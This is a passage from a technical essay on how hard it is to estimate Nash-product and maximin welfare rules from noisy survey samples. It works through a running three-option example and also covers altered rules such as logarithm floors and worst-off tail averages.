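By contrast, a person with a very small positive gain hardly matters in a large population. If one person in ten million gains 0.000001 from B instead of 0.59, B's mean log gain falls by about 0.0000013. That person's gain would have to be below about $10^{-45{,}000}$ to cancel B's lead over A. The exact Nash ranking depends on the difference between such a gain and zero, which no questionnaire can detect.

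Negative gains are also a problem, because the log gain is undefined for anyone an option leaves worse off than the disagreement point. Many policies that affect ten million people will harm at least one of them. Bargaining theory avoids this by considering only options that everyone prefers to the disagreement point. A sample can't confirm that an option meets this condition, though it can show that one doesn't.

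Cousins (2023), in *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare*, considers the ethics of the same property. The paper's zero barrier axiom requires welfare to approach zero as any group's utility does, which discourages extreme harm to a small group. Another axiom requires welfare to rise whenever anyone's utility rises, even if someone else has zero utility. The Nash rule satisfies the first axiom and violates the second. Cousins describes the violation as a form of "minority rule", because welfare cannot rise unless the group at zero gains. The two axioms are incompatible, so any power mean with the zero barrier shares this drawback.

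### When groups have averages near zero

Applying the Nash rule to group averages avoids some of these difficulties. A person with a gain of zero only lowers their group's average, and noise mostly cancels out within a large group before the surveyor takes the logarithm. But two examples by Cousins show that the geometric mean can still be very hard to estimate when a group's average is close to zero.

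In the first example, two groups have equal weight. Everyone in group 1 has a utility of 1. In group 2, a share q of people have a utility of 1 and the rest have 0, so the group's average is q and the geometric mean of the two averages is $\sqrt{q}$.

Suppose the surveyor questions m people from group 2 and all of them have a utility of 0. This always happens if q = 0, and it happens with probability $(1-q)^m$ otherwise. If $\sqrt{q}$ is more than 2ε, no single estimate can be within ε of both 0 and $\sqrt{q}$. A surveyor who wants a failure probability of at most δ in either case therefore needs m large enough that $(1-q)^m\le\delta$. With q just above 4ε², this gives approximately

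$$m\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{4\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a tolerance of 0.01 and a failure probability of 5%, the surveyor needs about 7,500 people. To show only that group 2's average is below 0.01, 300 answers of zero would be enough. But 7,500 is still fewer than the 18,445 that Hoeffding's bound requires for an ordinary mean. The Nash product with two equal groups is therefore harder to estimate than it looks, but this example doesn't show that estimating it is impractical.

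The second example gives group 2 a weight of w and group 1 a weight of 1 − w. The geometric mean becomes $q^w$, and the same argument requires approximately

$$m\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{(2\varepsilon)^{1/w}}.$$

| Weight of group 2 | Sample needed, tolerance 0.01 | Sample needed, tolerance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,500 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 29 million |

At a tolerance of 0.01, reducing the weight w from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the number of people required from a few thousand to millions of times the world's population. This number grows without limit as w approaches zero.

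A group with less weight is harder to handle because the geometric mean must reach zero when the group's average does, whatever the weight. When the weight is small, the geometric mean stays high until the group's average is almost zero and then falls very steeply. If w = 0.1, the geometric mean is still 0.25 when the average of group 2 is one in a million.

A real group is finite, which limits how many people the surveyor must question, but the limit may not help much. Suppose group 2 has a million members and a weight of 0.1, and either nobody or exactly one of them has a utility of 1. The geometric mean is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The surveyor must question 950,000 members to have a 95% chance of finding that one person.

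### The missing Lipschitz property

The examples work because the geometric mean, unlike the arithmetic mean, is not Lipschitz continuous. A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant λ such that an error of at most η in every input changes the output by at most λη. For the arithmetic mean, λ = 1. The geometric mean of two equally weighted groups is the square root of the product of their averages, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero, so no λ is large enough.

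The geometric mean has a weaker property, Hölder continuity. Cousins proves that for utilities between 0 and 1, an error of at most η in one group's average changes the geometric mean by at most $\eta^{w}$, where w is that group's weight. An error of 0.0001 can change it by up to 0.01 if the weight is 0.5, and by up to 0.40 if the weight is 0.1. For any given weights, a finite sample is therefore enough to estimate the geometric mean to within ε, and its size is of order $\varepsilon^{-2/w}$, where w is the smallest weight. This size is unbounded only if the sample must be enough for every possible set of weights.

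Several results suggest that the worst case is confined to a narrow region. According to *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022), power means like Nash don't necessarily require unlimited samples, even though they aren't Lipschitz continuous. The geometric mean has no jumps, and a plug-in estimate of it converges, though perhaps slowly. The paper contrasts power means with the price of anarchy, which measures how much selfish behaviour reduces welfare. That measure can jump when utilities change slightly, so no estimator of it converges in general.

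The geometric mean becomes more sensitive to the lowest group average as that average approaches zero. If group 2 has a weight of 0.1 and an average of at least 0.1, an error of 0.01 in that average changes the geometric mean by only about 0.008. In this range, a group with a small weight has a small influence, as one would expect.

When a group's mean utility is near zero, the errors are large even in moderately sized samples. In one of Cousins's simulations, the majority (weight 2/3) has a mean utility of 0.999 and the minority (weight 1/3) has 0.001, so the true geometric mean is 0.10. With 100 noisy observations per group, each group's average has a standard error of 0.029. If the minority's average is one standard error too high, the estimate is 0.31, three times the true value. If it is one standard error too low, the average is negative and has no logarithm.

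### Evidence from inequality measurement

Economists who measure income inequality have met the same difficulty, because one common inequality index is closely related to the Nash product. The mean logarithmic deviation is the logarithm of the arithmetic mean minus the mean of the logarithms. Applied to gains, it gives

$$L=\ln U-\text{mean logarithmic deviation}.$$

The inequality index is 0.024 under A, 0.002 under B and zero under C, where everyone gains the same. Estimating the Nash product therefore amounts to estimating a mean and this index together.

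Cowell and Victoria-Feser (1996), in *Robustness Properties of Inequality Measures*, study what happens to such indices when some of the data are wrong. They find that contamination can severely distort the picture of a distribution, to an extent that depends on the index. Their main tool is the influence function, which measures how much a statistic moves, per unit of contamination, when a tiny share of the data takes the value z. For the two means that matter here, it is

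$$\text{mean gain: } z-U,\qquad \text{mean log gain: } \ln z-L.$$

As z approaches zero, the first approaches −U, while the second falls without limit. A wrong value near zero can therefore lower a mean log gain by any amount, but can lower a mean gain only by a limited amount.

In the running example, suppose two respondents out of 1,000 gain 0.59 from B but an interviewer records 0.001 for each. B's estimated mean log gain falls by 0.0128, which is more than its lead over A, while its mean gain falls by only 0.0012. Overstating gains distorts the mean log gain less. Recording 5.9 instead of 0.59 for one respondent raises the mean log gain by 0.0023 and the mean gain by 0.0053.

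Cowell and Flachaire (2007), in *Income distribution and inequality measurement*, show that extreme values can also make confidence intervals unreliable, even with the standard bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the answers already collected. Their main concern is very high incomes, which matter less for a logarithm than very low ones. But the bootstrap can miss either extreme, because it only reuses answers from the original sample. If a sample from the running example happens to include nobody from the minority, every resample will leave them out too.

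Some statistics that focus on the poor are much less fragile. *Robustness properties of poverty indices* (Cowell and Victoria-Feser) finds that a widely used class of poverty measures is robust to contamination. The poverty gap, a standard measure, expresses each person's shortfall below a poverty line as a share of that line, so an income wrongly recorded as zero counts as 1, the maximum. A measure can therefore focus on the poor and still be estimated reliably, provided that no single person's contribution can grow without limit.

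### Errors that cancel and errors that need correction

The Nash rule has one statistical advantage over the utilitarian sum: errors in a person's scale cancel when options are compared, instead of changing that person's weight. When people use the scale very differently but their answers are otherwise precise, the Nash ranking may well be more reliable.

The advantage also holds for random errors that are proportional to the gain. If a person whose true gain is g reports g multiplied by a random factor c, the log of the reported gain is ln g + ln c. If c always has the same distribution, the average of ln c is the same for every option and cancels when options are compared. But noise in reported gains is unlikely to be proportional. A reported gain is the difference between two answers, and someone who moves from 0.80 to 0.82 can misjudge each level by as much as someone who moves from 0.30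 to 0.80, so the noise may not shrink with the gain.

For noise of this kind, one can try to correct the bias. Chesher and Schluter (2002), in *Welfare Measurement and Measurement Error*, derive approximate effects of measurement error on a variety of inequality and poverty measures. The effects depend on the variance of the error and on the distribution of the observed data, but not on the shape of the error distribution. An analyst who can estimate the error variance can therefore calculate corrected measures, which Chesher and Schluter illustrate with data on household spending in Indonesia. The same kind of approximation for the mean log gain is

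$$L\approx\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}\ln r_i+\frac{\nu^2}{2}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}\frac{1}{r_i^2}.$$

Retesting some respondents gives an estimate of ν². The correction works well if all gains are far above the noise. With ν = 0.1 and true gains of 0.5, it adds about 0.02, which removes most of the bias. But it becomes unstable when some reports are near zero, because 1/r² grows faster than the logarithm falls as r approaches zero. A single report of 0.01 among 1,000 adds 0.05 to the corrected estimate, almost five times B's lead over A.

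Alternatively, the analyst can model the true gains and the noise together, for example by assuming that the population has a few groups with different gains and that the noise is normally distributed. The analyst then fits the model to the reports and calculates L from the estimated distribution of true gains. The model can handle zero and negative reports because it treats them as low gains plus negative noise.

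The estimate still depends heavily on what the model assumes about gains near zero. In a sample of 1,000 with ν = 0.1, the average report of the ten minority members on A has a standard error of 0.032. That is too large to distinguish a true gain of 0.02 from one of 0.001, yet the difference changes A's mean log gain by 0.03, about three times B's lead.

Reducing the noise before taking logarithms requires fewer assumptions. If a person with a true gain of 0.2 answers four times, averaging the answers first cuts the bias from −0.125 to about −0.03, as long as the noise is independent each time. Averaging the four logarithms instead leaves the bias unchanged. A member of the minority, whose gain from A is only 0.02, would have to answer 100 times for averaging to reduce the bias to −0.125.

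Averaging across people is more practical if the surveyor can identify a group whose members have similar gains. B beats A under the Nash rule as long as the minority's gain from A is below about 0.057, so the surveyor doesn't need its exact value. With ν = 0.1 and independent noise, averaging the reports of about 30 minority members is enough to show that the gain is below this threshold at two standard errors. A simple random sample would need about 3,000 people to include that many. If gains differ within the group, the logarithm of the average gain is higher than the average of the members' logarithms, and averaging obscures the smallest gains.

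## Estimating a maximin value

The mean gain and the mean log gain include everyone's gain, so each answer is evidence about people who weren't surveyed. The minimum depends on one person's gain, and an exact answer from anyone else shows only that the minimum is no higher than their own gain. Mozafari and Niu's *A Handbook for Building an Approximate Query Engine*, a guide to designing databases that answer queries from samples, warns that evaluating a minimum or maximum this way is "often futile".

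### The chance of missing the worst-off

Suppose that all reports are exact and that a fraction q of the population is worst off. Then n independent draws all miss this group with probability $(1-q)^n$. To keep this below a failure probability δ, the surveyor needs

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\big(1/(1-q)\big)}\ \approx\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{q}.$$

Since ln 20 is almost exactly 3, about 3/q people are enough for 95% confidence of including at least one member of the group.

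| Worst-off group, out of ten million | Chance that 100 people miss it | Chance that 1,000 people miss it | Sample for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people | 37% | 0.004% | 300 |
| 10,000 people | 90% | 37% | 3,000 |
| 100 people | 99.9% | 99% | 300,000 |
| One person | 99.999% | 99.99% | 9,500,000 |

The 3/q rule doesn't hold for the last row, because the surveyor doesn't ask anyone twice. A sample of n people includes any particular person with probability n/N. To include the worst-off person with probability 0.999, the surveyor must question 99.9% of the population.

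In the running example, the minority is 1% of the population and all its members have the same gains, so finding one of them is enough. A sample of 1,000 exact reports almost always correctly ranks C first. Here maximin is easier to estimate than the Nash product, which also depends on the minority's share. But if the minority were only 100 people, a sample of 1,000 would miss all of them 99% of the time. The lowest sampled gains would then be 0.60, 0.59 and 0.55, and the surveyor would choose A, which gives those 100 people 0.02. If they were also less likely to answer, the sample would miss them even more often.

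The formula works even if the worst-off have different gains, because q can stand for the lowest-gaining fraction of any population. With 95% confidence, at most about 3/n of the population gains less than the lowest gain in the sample. Engineers use the same result to test designs against randomly drawn operating conditions. *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (2008) proves that the sample size is both necessary and sufficient, and *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) applies this kind of bound to worst-case performance. The bound limits how many cases are worse than the worst one sampled, but not how much worse they are. After 1,000 exact reports with a minimum of 0.55, up to about 30,000 people in ten million could still gain less, and they could gain 0.54 or lose everything they have.

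### How fast the sampled minimum falls

To say how far the sampled minimum is from the true one, we need an assumption about how many people have gains near the bottom. Write θ for the lowest possible gain, and suppose that the share of people within t of it is about $c\,t^{\beta}$ for small t. If β = 1, gains are spread evenly right down to θ. The larger β is, the fewer people there are near the bottom. The sampled minimum is more than t above θ only if all n people are, so

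$$\Pr(\text{sampled minimum}>\theta+t)\approx(1-c\,t^{\beta})^n\approx e^{-c\,n\,t^{\beta}}.$$

Setting this equal to δ gives an error of

$$t\approx\Big(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{c\,n}\Big)^{1/\beta},$$

which shrinks as $n^{-1/\beta}$. The assumption is standard in the theory of infinite-armed bandits, where a learner draws noisy rewards from more options than anyone could try. Wang, Baharav and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Best*, use it for the maximum of a distribution, and the results carry over to the minimum with the signs reversed.

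The table shows how many exact reports the surveyor needs to come within a given distance of θ with 95% confidence, assuming c = 1.

| β | Within 0.1 | Within 0.01 | Increase in sample to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 300 | 2 times |
| 2 | 300 | 30,000 | 4 times |
| 3 | 3,000 | 3 million | 8 times |
| 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 16 times |

When β is below 2, the error in the minimum shrinks faster than the error in a mean. *Nonparametric "regression" when errors are positioned at end-points* (2009) mentions a density that jumps at its end-point, where β = 1. The error in the end-point then falls as 1/n, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for the mean. So maximin is easy to estimate if many people are about as badly off as the worst-off person.

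Estimating the minimum is very hard when β = 4. The lowest gain in a sample of 1,000 averages 0.16, while the lowest among all ten million averages 0.016, so a surveyor who saw only the sample would overestimate the minimum tenfold.

The surveyor doesn't know β either. Carpentier and Valko (2015) prove in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* that a learner can estimate β well enough for their purposes, but only if the same pattern continues to the end of the distribution. The running example has no such pattern, because nobody's gain from A is between 0.02 and 0.60. A sample without anyone from the minority contains no sign that the distribution continues below 0.60.

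### No guarantee for every population

Without an assumption about the people near the bottom, no estimator of the minimum works for every population. Suppose that everyone in one population gains 0.5, while in another a single person gains 0 and everyone else gains 0.5. The surveyor gets identical data from the two populations unless the sample includes that person. An estimate within 0.2 of the truth for the first population is at least 0.3 too high for the second. To keep the failure probability at most δ for both, a surveyor with a fixed method of estimation must question at least a share 1 − δ of the population.

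This is why some research on infinite-armed bandits, such as *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (2018), studies how to find an option in the best fraction α of all options instead of the best one. Bounding the gap between that option and the best one again requires an assumption about the tail of the distribution.

### Noise pushes the minimum down

Without elicitation noise, the sampled minimum can be too high but not too low. Noise lowers it, because the lowest report tends to come from someone with a large negative error. If errors are independent and normal with standard deviation ν, about one in 740 is below −3ν, so a sample of 1,000 usually contains at least one. The table shows the plug-in estimate for option C, under which everyone truly gains 0.55. The last column uses the noise level from the Lebanese standard-gamble study.

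| People sampled | Average lowest error | Average lowest report, ν = 0.1 | Average lowest report, ν = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.51ν | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | −3.24ν | 0.23 | −0.16 |
| 10,000 | −3.85ν | 0.16 | −0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | −4.86ν | 0.06 | −0.52 |
| 10,000,000 | −5.30ν | 0.02 | −0.62 |

The estimate gets worse as the sample grows, and is worst when everyone is surveyed. With ν = 0.22, a census would make it look as if C seriously harms someone, although everyone gains at least 0.55.

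Noise lowers the minimum under every option, but by different amounts, so it can change the ranking. In a sample of 1,000, all 1,000 people have the lowest gain under C, and any of them could have a very negative error, while only about ten people are at 0.30 under B. If ν = 0.22 and the errors are independent between options, maximin wrongly ranks B above C in slightly more than half of samples. With a million people, it still does so in about a third.

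One correction is to calculate the average lowest error and add it back. Brunel, Klusowski and Yang (2018) analyse this in *Estimation of convex supports from noisy measurements*. They show that the most extreme of n normal errors concentrates around $\nu\sqrt{2\ln n}$, and that the corrected extreme converges on the true end-point if the density near it follows a pattern like the one above. But the remaining error shrinks only about as fast as $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. Going from 1,000 people to a million reduces it by 29%, and halving it from its level at 1,000 takes a trillion people. Brunel and colleagues cite a result for a slightly different model which suggests that no other method would converge much faster.

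The correction also requires the surveyor to know ν and the shape of the errors. Retesting gives a reasonable estimate of ν, but reveals little about the errors that matter here, which are so rare that only one person in 10,000 makes them. In a sample of realistic size, the right correction also depends on how many people are near the minimum. With ν = 0.1 and 1,000 people, the lowest report on A averages about −0.13, because it usually comes from one of ten minority members. Adding back 3.24ν gives 0.19, but the true minimum is 0.02.

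### Why the two errors don't cancel

Sampling error makes the estimated minimum too high and noise makes it too low, so at some sample size the two may cancel out. In the version of the example where the minority is only 100 people and ν = 0.1, a sample of 1,000 almost always misses the minority, and the lowest report on A averages about 0.28, far above the true minimum of 0.02. A sample of a million includes about ten of them, and the lowest report averages about −0.13. The average equals the true minimum at some sample size in between, but the surveyor would have to know the minority's size and gain to find it.

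The balance would also differ between options. Everyone has the same gain under C, so there is no sampling error for noise to offset, and the estimate is too low at every sample size. With 1,000 people, the lowest reports average about 0.28 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.23 for C. Noise brings the estimate for A closer to the truth, but the ranking is as wrong as it was with exact reports.

Recording mistakes can do more damage than normally distributed errors. Suppose that 1,000 exact reports include the minority, and that an interviewer then records 0.01 instead of 0.55 for one person under C. C's sampled minimum falls below A's 0.02, so B comes first. If one report in 2,000 contains a mistake like this, a sample of 1,000 has a 39% chance of at least one under any given option, and a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance. A sample large enough to find a rare group therefore contains many mistakes.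 A sample of 300,000 people would be expected to include three members of the group of 100 and about 150 mistaken reports per option. This is a problem even for someone who accepts letting a single extreme person decide, because the lowest report probably doesn't describe any real person's utility.

The same problem occurs in national statistics that use a less extreme measure. The World Bank's *Bottom coding for global poverty and inequality measurement* ranks 46 countries by the Prosperity Gap, which gives much greater weight to people far below a global standard of living. On the raw data, Norway ranked 41st, Austria 42nd and Sweden 44th, behind Peru at 36th, because a small share of people in the three European countries reported extremely low incomes. Some of these reports were probably errors, and others came from people temporarily living off savings.

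### An attempt to estimate the lowest living standard

*Are the world's poorest being left behind?* (Ravallion, 2016) estimates something close to a maximin value, the "consumption floor", which is the lowest level at which anyone in the developing world normally lives. Ravallion rejects the lowest observed consumption as an estimate because surveys typically ask about food over only a week or two, and someone may have had a bad week. He also points out that John Rawls, whose difference principle is often read as maximin, thought it too demanding to know who is literally the poorest.

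His estimator is a weighted average. Nobody whose observed consumption is above a cut-off $y^*$ can be at the floor, and below it the probability of being the poorest person falls in a straight line as consumption rises. With a cut-off of 1.25 dollars a day, someone observed at 25 cents gets four times the weight of someone observed at one dollar. The estimated floor is then

$$y^*\Big(1-\frac{P_2}{P_1}\Big),$$

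where $P_1$ is the average over the population of each poor person's shortfall below $y^*$, as a share of $y^*$, and $P_2$ is the average of the squares of these shares.

Between 1981 and 2011, the estimated floor rose only from 59 to 68 cents a day, while mean consumption rose from 2.70 to 5.23 dollars. The most recent surveys covered more than two million households, so sampling error was small. The 95% confidence interval still runs from 47 to 87 cents because the right cut-off is uncertain. Lowering the cut-off to one dollar reduces the average estimate over the period from 67 to 55 cents, and raising the cut-off to two dollars increases it to 90 cents.

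The method is far more stable than a raw minimum because no single household has much weight. But that stability comes from averaging over a large group, about a fifth of the population in 2010. The formula gives the same answer if every household appears ten times in the data, whereas a population ten times as large would normally include someone poorer. The result is a guess at the gain of the worst-off person among ten million, and its accuracy depends on the assumed weights.

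### Hard lower bounds

If nobody can be below some level, the surveyor can correct any report below it. Since 2024, the World Bank has replaced incomes and consumption from zero to 25 cents a day with 25 cents, at 2017 prices. It based this threshold on more than 800 consumption surveys and on the cost of the cheapest diet that keeps a person alive, which is at least 24 cents a day. After this change, Norway rose to 6th place, Austria to 14th and Sweden to 16th, while Peru fell to 42nd.

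This works for the Prosperity Gap because it is an average over many people, but it would not work for maximin. Every country with a report at or below the threshold would have a minimum of exactly 25 cents, so they would all tie.

A physical limit on living standards also doesn't limit gains, because someone with a comfortable life has far more to lose than someone near subsistence. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the only automatic limit is a gain of −1, which is the same for every option.

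A lower bound is more useful when it differs between options. If C comes with a legal right to compensation that guarantees everyone a gain of at least 0.50, the true minimum under C is at least 0.50, whatever people report. But this guarantee depends on enforcement. Ravallion notes that social safety nets were expanding rapidly in developing countries, often with the aim of raising the floor, in a period when his estimate of the floor hardly changed.

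### Looking for the worst-off people

Random sampling is a slow way to find a small group, so the surveyor may prefer to search where badly off people are likely to be. Cousins uses the term "conditional sampling" for choosing which group each observation comes from. If two groups have average utilities of 1 and 10, nearly all the effort should go to the first. Once the surveyor knows the second group's average to within 9, measuring it more precisely can't change the minimum.

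The same reasoning applies to individuals. Suppose that all 100 members of the small minority are on a register of 100,000 people. They make up 0.1% of the register, compared with 0.001% of the population, so the sample needed for 95% confidence falls from 300,000 to 3,000. Mozafari and Niu describe a similar technique for databases, stratified sampling, which keeps rare combinations of characteristics in the sample. However, it is difficult to choose the characteristics in advance. People missing from every register may be the worst off, and no sample drawn from the registers will include them.

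A search can put an upper bound on the minimum gain, but not a lower bound. One person with a confirmed gain of 0.02 under A proves that the minimum under A is at most 0.02, however the surveyor found that person. If the search finds no one with a low gain under C, people outside the search may still have one.

A search combined with a hard lower bound can identify the option with the highest minimum. If C guarantees everyone at least 0.50, the surveyor can prove that C has the highest minimum by finding one member of the minority with confirmed gains of 0.02 from A and 0.30 from B. This proof doesn't require a random sample or depend on the size of the population.

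### Rechecking the lowest reports

To confirm that a low gain is not just noise, the surveyor usually has to ask again. Wang and colleagues calculate that, under their assumptions, estimating the minimum to within ε requires about $\varepsilon^{-\beta}$ people and $\varepsilon^{-2}$ answers from each if everyone answers equally often, so the total number of answers grows as $\varepsilon^{-(2+\beta)}$. Their adaptive method asks everyone a few times, then in each round drops the people whose gains are clearly above the lowest and asks the rest more times. The total then grows only as $\varepsilon^{-\max(\beta,2)}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

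| Quantity | Answers needed to halve the tolerance, everyone asked equally | Answers needed to halve the tolerance, lowest rechecked |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 times as many | 4 times as many |
| Minimum, β = 1 | 8 times as many | 4 times as many |
| Minimum, β = 2 | 16 times as many | 4 times as many |
| Minimum, β = 4 | 64 times as many | 16 times as many |

Rechecking removes most of the extra error caused by noise, but it can't make up for a shortage of people near the bottom. Carpentier and Valko prove a matching limit for the related task of finding a near-extreme option. With n answers in total, no strategy can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$ when β is below 2, or than $n^{-1/\beta}$ when β is above 2. When β = 1, their method questions a number of people proportional to $\sqrt n$ and uses most of the answers to recheck them. When β is above 2, it uses a much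 larger share of the answers on new people.

In the running example, even simple rechecking helps a great deal. Suppose ν = 0.22 and, for each option, the surveyor returns to the 50 people who gave the lowest of 1,000 reports. For B, these 50 include at least one member of the minority in about 99% of samples. The surveyor sets aside the original reports, because they were selected for being low, and averages 16 new answers from each person, which reduces the noise to 0.055. The lowest average is then typically about 0.43 for C and 0.25 for B, so C is ahead again. Both figures are still below the true values of 0.55 and 0.30, but much closer than before.

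The surveyor should recheck anyone who could plausibly have the lowest value, including people whose first reports were high but unreliable. Cousins gives an example with two values, 4 ± 1 and 9 ± 8. Their minimum is between 1 and 5, and most of that uncertainty comes from the second value, even though its central estimate is higher.

The number of repeats is a practical obstacle. With gains spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ν = 0.1, the non-adaptive guarantee by Wang and colleagues requires 139 answers from each of 148 people for a tolerance of 0.05 and a failure probability of 5%. Adaptive rechecking reduces the repeats for most of these people, but not for those closest to the minimum. Nobody will answer the same question 139 times with independent errors, and repetition doesn't reduce an error that a person makes every time. For the few people who could decide the outcome, an interview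 by someone else or a check against records would usually be more useful than repeating the question.

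## Rules altered so that a sample can estimate them

When the data are not good enough to estimate a rule's outcome, a surveyor can change the rule instead of collecting more data. Estimates for Nash and maximin are unstable because a few of the worst-off people have so much influence on the result. Most of the alterations below limit that influence, which makes the estimate more stable but the rule less responsive to real hardship.

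### A floor under the logarithm

The simplest change to the Nash rule is to replace any gain below a small positive value c, the floor, with c itself before taking logarithms:

$$L_c(k)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\max\big(g_i(k),c\big).$$

If no gain exceeds 1, every logarithm now lies between ln c and 0, a range of ln(1/c). Hoeffding's bound then requires

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\big(\ln(1/c)\big)^2\,\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

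The floor also limits the effect of noise. With the floor applied, the logarithm has a slope of at most 1/c above the floor and zero below it, so an error of η in a report changes the result by at most η/c. Reports of zero or less no longer need special treatment.

The table shows the effect on the running example, for a tolerance of 0.01 and a failure probability of 5%.

| Floor c | Range of the logarithms | Sample required | B's lead over A in mean log gain |
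|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 880,000 | 0.0104 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 391,000 | 0.0104 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 166,000 | 0.0013 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 98,000 | −0.0057 |

Floors up to 0.02 don't change the ranking, because nobody gains less than that. Higher floors overstate the minority's gains under A, and A overtakes B at a floor of about 0.057. With normally distributed noise of ν = 0.1, A overtakes B at about 0.03, because the floor raises minority members' reports on A that are much too low but doesn't lower those that are much too high.

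The altered Nash rule no longer protects people whose gains fall below the floor. With a floor of c = 0.05, someone who gains 0.05, someone who gains nothing and someone whom the option ruins all count the same, and making any of them worse off doesn't lower the option's score. Unlike the original, the altered rule also depends on the scale each person uses to report gains. With a floor of 0.1, A comes first in the running example, but B would come first if the minority reported all their gains on a scale three times as wide.

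A shift is similar to the floor, but it adds a constant β to every gain before taking logarithms. Rosenfeld and Talmon (2021), in *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?*, asked students how a building manager should spend a budget, given which projects each resident approved of. When they used the Nash product, they gave every resident an initial utility of 0.01 so that the product could never be zero.

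The size of such a constant can decide the outcome. Suppose one set of projects gives three residents three approved projects each and a fourth resident none, while another gives all four residents one each. If utility is the number of approved projects plus an initial utility of 0.01, the products of the residents' utilities are 0.27 and 1.04, so the equal set wins. With an initial utility of 0.1, the products are 2.98 and 1.46, so the unequal set wins.

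Unlike a floor, a shift still distinguishes between people with very low gains, but it changes how much each person's gain counts. When β is large, ln(β + g) is close to ln β + g/β, which is linear in g. Cousins shows that any power mean approaches the utilitarian mean as the shift grows. In the running example, a shift of about 0.059 is enough for A to overtake B.

### The average of the worst-off

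Maximin becomes much easier to estimate if the rule averages over the worst-off fraction α of the population instead of looking for one person. Fan, Qi and Xu (2025), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, define this average as

$$T_\alpha(k)=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha F_k^{-1}(t)\,dt,$$

where $F_k^{-1}(t)$ is the gain that a share t of people fall below or equal under option k. At α = 1 it is the mean gain, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the lowest gain. In the running example, each option comes first for some values of α.

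| Worst-off fraction α | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.55 | C |
| 5% | 0.484 | 0.532 | 0.55 | C |
| 10% | 0.542 | 0.561 | 0.55 | B |
| 25% | 0.577 | 0.578 | 0.55 | B |
| 50% | 0.588 | 0.584 | 0.55 | A |

The plug-in estimate is the average of the lowest αn reports. If the reports are exact, its standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2+(1-\alpha)(q-T_\alpha)^2}{\alpha n}},$$

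where q is the gain at the cut-off and s is the standard deviation of gains below it. The second term in the numerator arises because the surveyor has to estimate the cut-off too. With gains between 0 and 1, the numerator can't exceed 1, so the required sample is of order 1/(αε²). Reducing α from 10% to 1% takes about ten times as many people. In the running example with α = 10%, B's lead over C reaches two standard errors at about 2,750 people.

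Fan and colleagues' bound on regret, the welfare lost by choosing from estimates, also grows as α falls, because only a fraction α of the sample informs the estimate. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) covers a wider class of cautious rules and finds that each rule's regret bound is the ordinary bound multiplied by a constant specific to that rule.

Noise still pushes the estimate down, because people with negative errors are more likely to fall into the tail. But unlike the error in a minimum, this error doesn't grow with the sample size. If everyone has the same true gain and noise is normal, the lowest 10% of reports average 1.75ν below the truth, whether the sample is a thousand people or ten million. With ν = 0.1, large samples put the three tail averages at about 0.38 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.37 for C. These are all far too low, but B still ranks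 first, although A and C have swapped places.

The rule no longer protects groups much smaller than α. With α = 10%, the tail contains a million of the ten million people. If 100 of them gain 0.02 instead of 0.60, the tail average falls by only 0.00006. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a larger α puts less weight on the most disadvantaged. In data from a US job-training experiment, they found that policies aimed at the bottom 25% or 30% performed well on various welfare measures, while policies aimed at the bottom 80% or the mean could cause substantial losses for the bottom 25%.

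The tail average is also the lowest mean that reweighting the population can produce if nobody's weight rises more than 1/α-fold. This matters for surveys with poor response rates. With α = 10%, the tail average allows for the worst-off having been up to ten times less likely to answer, but it can't help if they are missing from the data altogether.

### Groups, and whom to interview

Applying Nash or maximin to group averages lets the surveyor estimate a few averages instead of millions of individual gains. The amount of sampling needed then depends on how the surveyor finds members of each group, and Cousins distinguishes three ways. In joint sampling, every observation covers all groups, as when one representative of each group rates the same option. In mixture sampling, the surveyor interviews random people and records their groups. In conditional sampling, the surveyor chooses the group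 first and then draws a member.

Mixture sampling is slow for small groups. Reaching 1,000 members of a 1% minority takes about 100,000 interviews, compared with 1,000 if the surveyor has a list of members. Conditional sampling also lets the surveyor stop early in groups that can't affect the result. In the maximin example with group averages of 1 and 10, suppose individual utilities have a standard deviation of 3 in both groups. Estimating the first average to within 0.1 at two standard errors takes 3,600 people, but a handful is enough to show that the second is higher. Equal samples would nearly double the number of interviews without improving the estimate.

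For other rules, Cousins approximates the value of one more interview. The error bound $\varepsilon_i$ on group i's average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m_i}$, where $m_i$ is the number of people interviewed in that group, so one more interview narrows it by about $\varepsilon_i/(2m_i)$. Multiplying this by the slope of the power mean gives

$$\frac{\varepsilon_i}{2m_i}\times w_i\left(\frac{M_p}{\bar g_i}\right)^{1-p},$$

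with $w_i$ for the group's weight and $\bar g_i$ for its average gain. The last factor is 1 for the utilitarian rule. For Nash it is the geometric mean divided by the group's average, which is large for groups that gain little. If answers are equally noisy in both groups, making this value equal across groups gives the minority 4.5% of the interviews about option A under the utilitarian rule and 31% under Nash, although its members are 1% of the population.

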